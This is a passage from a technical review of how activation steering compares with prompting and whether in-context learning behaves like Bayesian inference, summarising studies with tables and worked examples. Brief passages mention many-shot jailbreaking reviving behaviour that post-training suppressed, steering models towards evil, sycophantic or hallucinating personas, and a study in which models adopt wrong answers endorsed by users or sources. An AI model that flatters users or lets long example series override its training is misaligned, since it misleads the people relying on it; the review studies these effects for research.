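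These results make it plausible that a few attention heads also summarise the persona shown in a set of examples. But a persona has to shape whole paragraphs, while naming a capital city takes only a word or two and has a clear right answer.

### A prompt written as an activation edit

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what a prompt does at every token of a long answer. They had a model answer a question under an instruction to be sycophantic, for example. They then ran the same answer through the model again without the instruction and compared the activations. For each token i,

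activation with the instruction = activation without it + Δ_i

This is true by definition, since Δ_i is the difference. Ordinary steering adds the same vector, m·d, to every token, so it could reproduce the instruction's effect exactly only if Δ_i had the same direction and length throughout the answer.

The instruction changed some tokens strongly and left others almost untouched. Its effect was consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could become more or less sycophantic. Heyman and Vandeputte found similarly uneven effects for other traits and models. Constant steering therefore strongly affects many tokens that an instruction would barely change.

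The effect of an instruction also builds up over the layers, which helps explain why steering works best in the middle of the network. In eight of nine model-trait combinations, the best layer for steering was the last one in which the instruction made a large new contribution, or the layer right after it. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) also reports that prompts change activations more at greater depth. The largest changes in that study came from pairs in which the starting prompt was irrelevant, so the size of a change is a poor measure of how well a prompt brings out a behaviour.

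To imitate the uneven pattern, Heyman and Vandeputte built Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) models, in which the strength depends on the activation:

new v = v + α·λ(v)·z, where λ(v) = max(0, v·w + b)

Here z is the steering direction and α sets the overall strength. If v·w + b is 2 at the start of a sentence and −1 in the middle of a word, the edit adds 2α·z at the start of the sentence and nothing in the middle of the word. Training finds the z, w and b that bring the edited activations as close as possible to those under the instruction, using only answers in which the instruction worked. One version edits a single layer and another edits every layer.

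The table compares these models with constant steering on persona traits. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 100, and the table gives average scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the strength of each steering method until its answers were as coherent as those given under the instruction.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
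| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector fitted to the prompt's effect, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vector fitted to the prompt's effect, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Letting the strength vary from token to token added 9 to 25 points when only one layer was steered. It made little difference when every layer was steered, and constant vectors then did about as well as the instruction or better. A steering method can therefore produce the trait without matching how the instruction's effect varies in strength across tokens.

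PSR models also did well on AxBench, which tests steering towards 500 concepts for each model. On its scale from 0 to 2, the all-layer version scored 0.87 in Gemma 2 2B, against 0.73 for prompting, and 1.12 in Gemma 2 9B, against 1.08 for prompting. PSR models were less successful with formatting instructions. Gemma 2 9B followed these 72% of the time with the best steering method, compared with 86% with a prompt. For several types of instruction, training barely brought the activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that no single direction could reproduce the prompt's effect.

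Heyman and Vandeputte then checked how closely each method matched the instruction's effect inside the network, using

relative error = length of (Δ from the instruction − Δ from steering) / length of (Δ from the instruction)

Without steering, the error would be 1. At the layer where steering was applied, the single-layer methods had errors above 1, so they left the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering would have. In later layers, the errors fell below 1. Even under constant steering, the pattern of stronger and weaker effects across tokens began to resemble the instruction's. The later layers had partly turned an artificial change in the activations into something more like the effect of a prompt.

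This is the best evidence here that prompts and steering converge on a common path. The all-layer PSR model came closer still. From layer 10 onwards, it matched the activations under the instruction better than a differently worded instruction for the same trait did. But Heyman and Vandeputte tested persona traits only with instructions, and worked examples may have different effects.

### Replacing one prompt token with one steered token

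A prompt adds new tokens for attention to draw on, while steering can only alter the activations of existing tokens. But Zhu and Zhu (2026) proved in *One Token Can Be Enough* that, for a single attention head, shifting one existing token's activation can give exactly the same output as adding a prompt token. The main condition is that some change to the activation alters how much attention the token receives without changing its value vector.

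The invented head from the start of this section shows how the proof works. The last word of the question had weight 1 and value 2, and the added prompt token had weight 3 and value 6. To replace both, the steered word must have their combined weight, 4, and their weighted average value, (2 + 18) / 4 = 5. The output is then (6 + 20) / 10 = 2.6, the same as with the prompt token. Most shifts that change the value from 2 to 5 will also change the weight, but probably not to 4. The condition guarantees a direction that can correct the weight while leaving the value at 5.

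Zhu and Zhu built this shift for one particular query. It stays exact for other queries only if they differ from the original in certain directions. For queries outside this set, the error is at most proportional to their distance from it. Each additional prompt token or steered token can shrink the set, and in experiments on OLMo 3 7B, more tokens generally led to larger errors. A persona prompt with 128 examples contains thousands of tokens, so a single vector is much less likely to match it closely than to match a short prompt.

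The proof also depends on conditions that a running model does not meet:

- It holds all other activations fixed, whereas a real prompt token changes the activations of the tokens after it.
- It covers one layer. Earlier edits change what later layers receive, so matching one layer does not guarantee a match across the network.
- It covers one head. All the heads in a layer use the same activation, and Zhu and Zhu give an example with two heads in which no single shift works for both.
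- It leaves out the normalisation and the position information that real attention uses.

The theorem therefore shows that a steered token can imitate a prompt token within one head, but not that ordinary steering vectors do so. In OLMo 3 7B, difference-of-means vectors for safety pointed only partly in the same direction as the vectors that best matched a safety prompt.

A prompt comes only at the beginning, yet it affects the whole answer. Steering only a few tokens at the start might do the same, because a steered token leaves altered keys and values for later tokens. Zhu and Zhu tested this with Prefix Steering, which adds the vector either at the last token of the prompt alone or at that token and the next few.

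The experiments covered four models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. The targets were refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem, plain text and boxed. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer and did less damage to accuracy on general questions or mathematics. Steering did better than prompting on refusals and plain-text answers, while prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers. The formatting tasks are especially informative about how long the effect lasts, because the model writes out its reasoning before the final answer.

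Steering fewer tokens usually requires a stronger vector. Suppose two steered tokens receive 1/4 and 3/4 of a head's attention. Steering only the token that receives 1/4 then takes about four times the strength to have the same effect on the head's output. Among the strengths Zhu and Zhu tried, the one predicted by this rule gave the closest match on average.

It is unclear how the effect lasts. In one case, steering a single token led the model to begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. The altered activation may have kept influencing the answer, which would be more like a lasting change of belief. Or the word "Sorry" may have been enough, since a refusal naturally follows it. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. A further experiment could give the unsteered model the same opening word and measure how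 often it refuses.

### Whether steering recreates the prompt's activation

If a function vector works because it puts the model in the state that correct examples would have produced, then copying the activation from a prompt with correct examples should have the same effect, and the vector should work when it is no larger than the change those examples make. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested both predictions.

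They used present-to-past conversion in Qwen2.5 7B and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 64 questions per model, they prepared one prompt with ten correct examples and another with the answers shuffled. They then edited the final token's activation on the shuffled prompt and measured the change in the log-odds of the right answer against an alternative. As a reference, they copied in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later layer. This raised the log-odds by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, and produced the right answer every time. The table gives the other effects as fractions of that gain.

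| Edit on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct prompt's activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add the function vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the natural change, enlarged to the size of the function vector | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Add the other task's function vector at the same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
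| Add a random vector of the same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Both predictions failed. Copying the correct activation at one layer produced less than 2% of the reference gain, and so did the vector at its natural size. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, several other vectors of that size worked at least as well, including one for the wrong task, so the effect was not specific to the intended task. In Llama, only the correct function vector worked.

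Hendel and colleagues also replaced an activation at one layer, but they kept most of the accuracy. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. Hendel and colleagues searched for the layer where replacement worked best, whereas Shih and colleagues chose the layer and strength at which adding a function vector worked well. Their layer was the seventh block in Qwen and the eighth in Llama, and the attention heads from which they built their vectors all come later. At the chosen layer, the correct examples may not yet have had much effect on the final token, so copying its activation would have transferred little.

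The experiment shows that steering can work well without recreating the activation that examples produce at the steered layer. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a natural task state at another layer or spread over several tokens. They also tested only one task in each model.

The network might still turn the oversized vector into a natural task state in later layers. To test this, Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, keeping whatever the layers in between had computed. In all 14 cases, early subtraction removed the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when they subtracted the vector at about block 18 or later, by which point unrelated vectors of the same size also affected the answer.

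This seems to conflict with Heyman and Vandeputte's finding that steered activations become more like prompted ones in later layers. Both results could be right if later layers respond to the added vector in a prompt-like way only while it is present. The studies also have different targets, with one covering persona traits in long answers and the other single words.

### Editing a value that the model goes on to use

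Shih and colleagues also found an edit that did change the information the model used in its computation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to follow a series of moves among eight states and write down the state after each move. One part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. At layer 12, they changed the activation of the token that recorded this bit so that the activation represented the opposite value, but they left the written token unchanged.

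The test is like checking a calculator that displays 7 while its memory holds 4. If "+2" gives 6 and "×2" gives 8, the calculator is working from its memory. Similarly, the edited model applied the next move to the altered bit. Its next state agreed with the edit 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. Changing the next move changed the result as the rules required, so the edit had not just forced a fixed answer. The researchers call such an editable value a register. The result also held in Mistral 7B, but not in models fine-tuned only on final answers.

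They then applied function-vector steering to the first version of this task. It produced the intended next state 64% of the time, not far below the register edit's 80%. But the steering edit was more than twice as large as the register edit, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the part of the activation that held the register. Someone who saw only the answers could have wrongly concluded that both edits changed the same stored value.

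The same caution applies to personas, because equal shifts in the log-odds of a yes/no answer don't show that steering gives the model the same belief in a persona as examples would. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues requires only these equal shifts, so it can hold even if examples and steering produce different activations. A stronger test, modeled on the register experiment, would give the steered model new evidence and check whether its answers change as that belief predicts.

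## In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Attention explains how examples reach a model's answer, but not why their effect should follow Bayes' rule. To explain this, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a model must infer a hidden property of each document to predict the next word, and that it makes the same kind of inference when it reads a prompt full of examples.

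### Hidden concepts in pretraining text

In the theory of Xie and colleagues, every pretraining document has a hidden concept that governs which words tend to follow which. In a short biography, for example, a name usually leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. Nothing in the text labels the concept, so the model has to work it out from the words so far. If a model predicts such text perfectly, its predictions must equal

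p(y|x) = sum over c of p(y|c)·p(c|x)

where x is the text so far, y is a possible continuation and c is a concept. Each concept makes its own prediction, and the model averages them, weighted by the posterior probability of each concept. (The prediction p(y|c) also depends on the question, which the formula omits for brevity.) Nobody has to build Bayes' rule into the network, because any perfect predictor of such text would give these probabilities.

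Xie and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was". Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two concepts are possible, a list of nationalities with prior probability 0.2 and a list of occupations with prior probability 0.8. The next word is "Polish" with probability 0.9 under the nationality concept and 0.05 under the occupation concept. Each example that gives a nationality is six times as probable under the nationality concept.

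| Examples | Belief in "nationalities" | Log-odds | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −1.4 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 4.0 | 0.88 |

With two examples, the last column is 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.05, or about 0.82. The examples contain no information about Curie. They only indicate that the task is to give her nationality, which the model learned in pretraining. The probability of "Polish" levels off at 0.9 as the model becomes more certain of the concept.

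Real prompts differ from pretraining text, since no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples the model still identifies the right concept, as long as each example provides more information about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples can obscure. Their proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly, that the prompt's concept occurs in that distribution, and that a hidden Markov model produced each document. A hidden Markov model moves through a series of hidden states, each of which determines the probabilities of the next token.

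They tested the theory by training small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text with five concepts. The networks answered more accurately when the prompt had more examples or longer ones. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept or when the prompt followed a concept absent from training. If the same holds for personas, examples can only bring out a character the model has already learned to simulate, as Marks and colleagues suggest.

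Other results fit the theory less well. A 16-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, predicted the artificial text about equally well, with losses of 1.33 and 1.35, but the transformer answered 85% of the prompts correctly and the LSTM 96%. If both had learned the pretraining distribution equally well, their accuracies should have been closer. Reordering the same four examples also changed a smaller transformer's accuracy by 10% to 40%. A simple sum of evidence would not depend on order, though the joins between examples could make order affect even an ideal predictor's answers somewhat.

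### How evidence adds up

Examples that are independent for a given concept each add their own log Bayes factor, so an ideal learner's log-odds rise in a straight line:

log posterior odds after N examples = log prior odds + N·b

where b is the average log Bayes factor of one example. In the Curie example b is 1.8, the logarithm of 6. The proof by Xie and colleagues relies on the same steady growth, because the evidence against every wrong concept increases in proportion to the number of examples. The ideal learner's remaining doubt therefore shrinks exponentially.

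Language models learn more slowly than this. Researchers have described their learning curves with a power law,

distance from the final level = C·n^(−α)

where n is the number of examples and C and α are constants. Each doubling of n reduces the distance by the same proportion, so going from 64 examples to 128 achieves only as much, proportionally, as going from one to two. Such curves became a safety concern through many-shot jailbreaking, in which long series of examples bring back behaviour that post-training had suppressed.

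A model can update well and still produce a slow curve. The examples may overlap, so that a tenth statement about manipulating people adds little information beyond the first nine. Averaging can also hide faster learning, since a mixture of exponential curves with different speeds may look like a power law.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the learning curve from Bayes' rule. In its two-task form, the expected probability of the next correct example after n examples is

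[ρ₊·P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊·P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋·P₋^(Kn)]

Here ρ₊ is the prior probability of the demonstrated task and P₊ is the probability of a correct example under that task. ρ₋ and P₋ are the same quantities for the alternative. K is an efficiency coefficient. With K = 1 each example counts as one full observation, and with K = 0.5 two examples count as one.

The formula is the same weighted average as before. The posterior odds of the demonstrated task are

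(ρ₊/ρ₋)·(P₊/P₋)^(Kn)

and their logarithm rises in a straight line with slope K·log(P₊/P₋). A low K makes the line less steep but does not bend it.

Arora and colleagues compared their formula with two power laws and a logistic curve. The table gives each one's typical error as a fraction of the average probability, so lower is better. The first two columns are for small networks trained on artificial text of the kind Xie and colleagues used, and the last is for seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion weights.

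| Formula | Fit to the whole curve | Prediction from the first 5% of the curve | Fit to instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian formula was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning. In the other two columns the formulas are nearly tied, and most of the differences for the instruction-tuned models were not statistically significant. A good fit to a learning curve is therefore weak evidence that a model is Bayesian, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown this. The main advantage of their formula is that its parameters have meanings we can check against other evidence. On the artificial text, where all five tasks were equally common, the fitted priors were roughly equal, and K was generally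 higher when the examples were longer.

### What post-training changes

The formula can also be used to find out what post-training does to an unwanted behaviour. If post-training only lowers the prior, the learning curve shifts to the right without changing shape. In the Curie example, dividing the prior odds by 36 would shift it by exactly two examples. If post-training damages the model's knowledge of the behaviour, P₊ falls, which makes learning slower and lowers the final level.

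Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction-tuned version had lower priors for harmful answers and three unwanted personality traits, but the posterior for these behaviours still approached its maximum with enough examples. They concluded that instruction tuning had made the behaviours less probable before any examples, but no harder to learn from them. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that post-training ties a model only loosely to its Assistant character.

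Arora and colleagues' experiments on small networks suggest that post-training can change more than the prior. After a little fine-tuning on one of the five tasks, the prior moved sharply towards that task, while what the network had learned about the others changed little. But direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, lowered the probability of correct examples within every task, even the preferred one, and all four formulas fitted worse as training went on. The conclusion that only the prior changes therefore rests on a single pair of full-sized models and might not hold for a different training method.

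### A discount on evidence

Bigelow and colleagues correct for slow learning differently. They raise N to a power smaller than one, so each new example adds less than the one before. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) derived a similar expression in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, but for the training of a network.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on mixtures of tasks. In one setting, each training sequence listed balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns. A transformer can memorise the urns and infer which one the balls came from, or it can estimate the urn's proportions using only the balls drawn so far. Both strategies are Bayesian, but memorising uses a prior that includes only the urns in the training data, while estimating uses one that allows for any urn.

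They then treated training itself as Bayesian learning about which strategy to use:

log-odds of memorising = γ·N^(1−α)·(advantage in loss) − (penalty for complexity)

Here N is the number of training steps. An ideal learner would gain one unit of evidence from each step, so the first term would be proportional to N. Neural networks gain less, because their excess loss at step n falls as A/n^α. The sum of this loss over N steps grows as N^(1−α). Wurgaft and colleagues divided the sum by the loss that an ideal learner would remove in one step to get the effective number of observations, γ·N^(1−α). If α is 0.5, four times as much training provides twice as much evidence.

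The formula, with three fitted parameters, closely predicted the networks' outputs, with an average rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn setting. But Wurgaft and colleagues left sudden changes within a prompt to future work. Their derivation applies to shots only if loss also falls as a power law in the number of shots. Measured learning curves suggest that it does, so the discount on shots describes those curves but doesn't explain why a network undervalues later examples.

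A hypothetical example shows how the discount changes the curve. An ideal learner and a discounted learner both start at log-odds of −4. After N shots, the ideal learner has gained 0.25N and the discounted learner has gained √N, so both reach even odds at 16 shots.

| Shots | Ideal log-odds | Ideal probability | Discounted log-odds | Discounted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | −4 | 0.02 |
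| 4 | −3 | 0.05 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.98 | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 12 | 1.00 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 128 | 28 | 1.00 | 7.3 | 1.00 |

The discounted learner changes its mind earlier and takes longer to become certain. Its log-odds still grow without limit, and its prior never fades.

### A test that applies to any prior

Researchers had called the estimating strategy non-Bayesian, because memorising would have been optimal for the tasks in the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that estimating is also optimal if the prior favours simpler strategies, and that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. This is a fair point, but it makes the Bayesian account hard to refute, since one can explain away many failures by choosing a suitable prior.

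Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, therefore tested a requirement that holds whatever the prior. It applies to exchangeable data, meaning data for which every ordering is equally probable. Flips of a single coin are exchangeable, and so are persona examples in random order. For such data, a Bayesian learner's predictions have the martingale property:

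p(outcome n+1 is z | first n outcomes) = p(outcome n+k is z | first n outcomes), for every k ≥ 1

The learner has not seen the outcomes between n and n+k, so it must fill them in from its own predictions. Under the martingale property, these filled-in outcomes cannot change its forecast on average.

Suppose a learner has observed x and imagines one more outcome, z. Its belief in a concept c may go up or down, but the average over all possible outcomes is

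sum over z of p(z|x)·p(c|x, z) = sum over z of p(c, z|x) = p(c|x)

which is the belief it started with. For example, take a learner that gives a probability of 0.75 to a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and 0.25 to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Its forecast of heads is 0.65. If it imagines a head, the forecast for the next flip rises to 0.754, and if it imagines a tail, it falls to 0.457. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 0.65 × 0.754 + 0.35 × 0.457 = 0.65, the original forecast.

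Falck and colleagues use a drug trial to show why this matters in practice. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the rest. If the invented results shift the model's average forecast, that shift is not based on any new data from the trial.

To test the property, they gave six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, a series of observations and had them generate many continuations. They checked whether the average drifted along the continuation, and whether each outcome was related to near and distant later outcomes in the same way. After 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more flips, though GPT-4 was the main exception. The models failed more often when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other versions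 of the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a made-up diagnosis task written in words.

Falck and colleagues consider the Bayesian hypothesis refuted. Some of the failures could come from a model that is only approximately Bayesian, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one error over 25 steps and a 63% chance over 100. For this reason, they mostly kept the continuations short and removed outliers, which makes the failures on the bell-curve data harder to attribute to accumulated error.

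A more basic limitation is that a learner can be perfectly Bayesian and still fail if it expects order to matter. Someone who suspects that the coin may be swapped has good reason to give recent flips more weight. Ordinary text also has an order, and even the ideal predictor in Xie and colleagues' theory would not treat its examples as fully exchangeable. The results are therefore evidence against a learner that ignores order, which a formula based only on the number of shots assumes.

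### Coin flips and forgetting

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They first asked several open models to predict a coin flip, using 50 different wordings, and all the models favoured heads. When told how often the coin landed heads, base models generally still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better. Including actual flips in the prompt had more effect than describing the coin. As few as three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the true rate, but even 100 did not remove the error.

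Gupta and colleagues then followed the predictions through a sequence of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway. A standard Bayesian learner keeps a count of heads and a count of tails, each starting from a prior value, and predicts heads with probability heads/(heads + tails). To allow for forgetting, Gupta and colleagues multiplied both counts by a discount factor γ before adding each new flip:

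new count = γ·old count + 1 if the flip matches, or + 0 if it does not

With γ = 1 the learner forgets nothing. The fitted values were all below 1:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Discounting limits the total weight of all past flips to 1/(1 − γ), which is about 8 flips for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fewer than 2 for the instruction-tuned version. Their predictions therefore mostly repeat the most recent flips. Gupta and colleagues describe the models' behavior as Bayesian updating with a slight discount and attribute most of the errors to poor priors, but the discount is larger than that description suggests.

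Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, extended the method to a loaded die and to numbers drawn from a bell curve. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same three models. The favoured face of the die, or the centre of the curve, changed after 50 of the 100 observations. The best γ was below 1 for every model, and the difference between a model and its best discounted learner typically made up less than 13% of the total error.

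In both studies the source of the data changed, so some forgetting was appropriate, and a Bayesian learner that expected changes would also forget. On such data, learners that discount older examples describe the models better than a learner with perfect memory. The results don't show that the models would forget as quickly when every example supports the same conclusion.

The distinction matters for personas because exponential forgetting and a power-law discount predict different things. Zhang and colleagues apply the discount by raising the old belief to the power γ before each update. With two concepts, this gives

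new log-odds = γ·old log-odds + b

With γ = 0.5 and b = 1, a learner that starts at −4 moves to −1, then 0.5, then 1.25, and never gets past 2. Its prior soon stops mattering, and so would any steering that only shifted that starting point. Under a power-law discount, the prior keeps its full effect and the accumulated evidence has no upper limit. Many-shot experiments support the power law for personas, since Bigelow and colleagues chose persona tasks on which models keep improving over dozens of examples. Their main model was the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, whose fitted memory for coin flips was less than two flips long. The discount therefore seems to depend on the task, so a value measured with coin flips can't simply be applied to personas.

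### Acting like a Bayesian and computing a posterior

A network can make exact Bayesian predictions without representing a belief. Suppose a learner initially considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. After k heads in n flips, Bayes' rule gives the next flip a (k + 1)/(n + 2) probability of heads, so seven heads in ten flips give 8/12, or about 0.67. A network could calculate this directly from the number of heads and flips, without assigning probabilities to the possible biases.

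The format of a test can make such shortcuts easier. *BayesBench* (2026), which evaluates how models' beliefs change over many turns, has one prompt format that reports coin flips one at a time and then includes the running totals in the final message. A model could forecast well from the totals alone, without tracking the individual flips.

Arora and colleagues' formula predicts the average probability over many prompts and treats all examples as equally informative. A model could match this average closely while reacting too strongly to some examples and ignoring others. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the order of the examples had a large effect, which suggests that individual prompts may not behave like the average.

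To show that a network computes a posterior, researchers would need to find an internal quantity that tracks it, edit that quantity, and check that every prediction that depends on it changes accordingly. Shih and colleagues did something similar for the hidden bit in their state-tracking task. The evidence from probability tasks is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues found that one model's final-layer activations fell into two clusters, one from before the data changed and one from after. But the recent observations also differed between the two periods, so the clusters may only reflect what the model had just read.

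Findings on attention also conflict. Gupta and colleagues found almost no relation between how much a model attended to part of a sequence and how good its estimate was. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.85 in Llama 3.1 8B between attention to past evidence and departures from the discounted learner, yet in their introduction they describe attention and the quality of inference as unconnected.

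Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, studied how current models respond to claims instead of examples. They took factual questions that a model could answer correctly and added a statement endorsing a wrong answer. The four models in this test, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt described the statement's source as more accurate. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

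A Bayesian learner would also give more weight to a more reliable source, but so would many non-Bayesian learners. Shapira and colleagues do not test whether the size of the change is right, and they use Bayes' rule to judge updates, not to describe how models make them. A direct test would compare the shift in log-odds with the shift that the source's stated accuracy implies.

Their experiments on the internals of two smaller models tell us more about the mechanism. They found 1,000 weights that supported agreement with a user's false claims and set those weights to zero. The models then also responded less to corrections from reliable sources, but they could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt. If a single mechanism weighed all the evidence in a prompt, damaging it should have impaired both abilities. The label task may have been easy enough for the damaged models to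 do anyway, but the result suggests that models process claims and examples at least partly separately, even though Bayes' rule treats both as evidence.

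## The model that treats steering as a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues specified a formula for each term of Bayes' rule in log-odds form. The terms are the log Bayes factor, which comes from the examples, and the log prior odds, which steering shifts. Their combined formula, the belief dynamics model, has four fitted parameters and predicts a language model's answers from the number of examples N and the steering strength m. It depends on several assumptions, some much safer than others.

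### What the examples contribute

The formula allows only two possibilities: the target persona c, and its complement c′, which covers every way of behaving that does not fit c. One of the two must hold, so the belief in c depends only on the odds between them:

p(c|x) = σ(log prior odds + log Bayes factor)

The formula also equates this belief with the probability of the answer that matches the persona, which an experimenter can measure. (Bigelow and colleagues print one intermediate step with minus signs inside the sigmoid, which come from another sign convention. With the standard sigmoid, higher log-odds always mean a higher probability.)

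For the likelihood, they borrow a rule from research on how people learn concepts. A concept loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for every example whose label it does not predict. A yes/no question has only two labels, so any label that fits c counts against c′, and vice versa:

log Bayes factor ∝ (number of labels that fit c) − (number that do not)

In the persona experiments, every label fits c, so the evidence is proportional to N. This rule treats all examples as equally informative. For example, agreeing that people should look after their own interests would count as much towards psychopathy as agreeing to do whatever it takes to get what one wants.

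An ideal learner would take this evidence at full value. Because language models learn more slowly, Bigelow and colleagues multiply it by a constant γ and by N^(−α), a discount they adapt from the work of Wurgaft and colleagues on training:

log Bayes factor = γ·N^(−α)·N = γ·N^(1−α)

With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, 16 matching examples contribute 16/4 = 4 to the log-odds. If four of the 16 had the opposite label, the contribution would be (12 − 4)/4 = 2. Bigelow and colleagues used only matching labels, so their experiments do not test the second case.

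### What steering contributes

The steering term comes from the linear representation hypothesis. If the network represents a persona as a direction in activation space, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation v is enough to recover the persona's log-odds:

log-odds of c = w·v + k

Here w is a vector of weights, w·v is its dot product with the activation, and k is a constant. Steering replaces v with v + m·d, which gives

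w·(v + m·d) + k = (w·v + k) + m·(w·d)

Steering therefore adds a·m to the log-odds, where a = w·d. Since a does not depend on v, the shift is the same for every prompt. In the ideal case, w equals d, and a is the squared length of d. A vector made by contrastive activation addition only approximates the persona's true direction, so Bigelow and colleagues estimate a from the data.

They also assume that the directions of different concepts are nearly perpendicular. The constant shift does not require this assumption, but without it, steering towards one persona would also move the network towards others.

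A stronger assumption is that the activation at the steered layer contains everything in the prompt that bears on the persona. Later layers of a transformer can still attend to the examples, so they may add evidence after the steering. The effects of this evidence and the steering will still add up if the later layers combine them linearly, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that.

The shift can also be constant only for moderate values of m. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, proposed a version for stronger steering:

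log-odds = (prompt's contribution + a·m)·D(m) + constant

D(m) is close to 1 for weak steering and falls as steering pushes the activation away from the activations the network normally produces. Because D(m) also multiplies the prompt's contribution, strong steering shifts different prompts by different amounts, so it no longer resembles a change of prior, which would shift them all equally.

### The complete formula

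Adding the two contributions to the initial log-odds b gives the belief dynamics model:

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b | Log-odds of the persona with no examples and no steering |
| a | Log-odds that each unit of steering strength adds |
| γ | Log-odds that the first example adds |
| α | How quickly further examples lose value. At 0 they all count equally, and at 0.5 it takes four times as many examples to double the evidence |

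The transition point N* is the number of examples at which the persona becomes more probable than not. Setting the log-odds to zero and solving for N gives

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If a·m + b is above zero, there is no transition, because the language model favours the persona before it has seen any examples.

Take the invented values a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The log-odds are then m − 4 + √N, and the probability of the matching answer is:

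| Strength m | N = 0 | N = 4 | N = 9 | N = 16 | N = 25 | N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 4 |

One unit of steering replaces fewer examples as m rises. Raising m from −1 to 0 replaces nine examples, from 0 to 1 replaces seven, and from 1 to 2 replaces five. Each unit of steering adds the same amount to the log-odds, but later examples add less than earlier ones, so it takes more of the later examples to match one unit of steering.

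The table also shows that small changes matter most near the transition point. With nine examples, raising m from 0 to 2 increases the probability from 0.27 to 0.73. With no examples, the same steering increases it only from 0.02 to 0.12.

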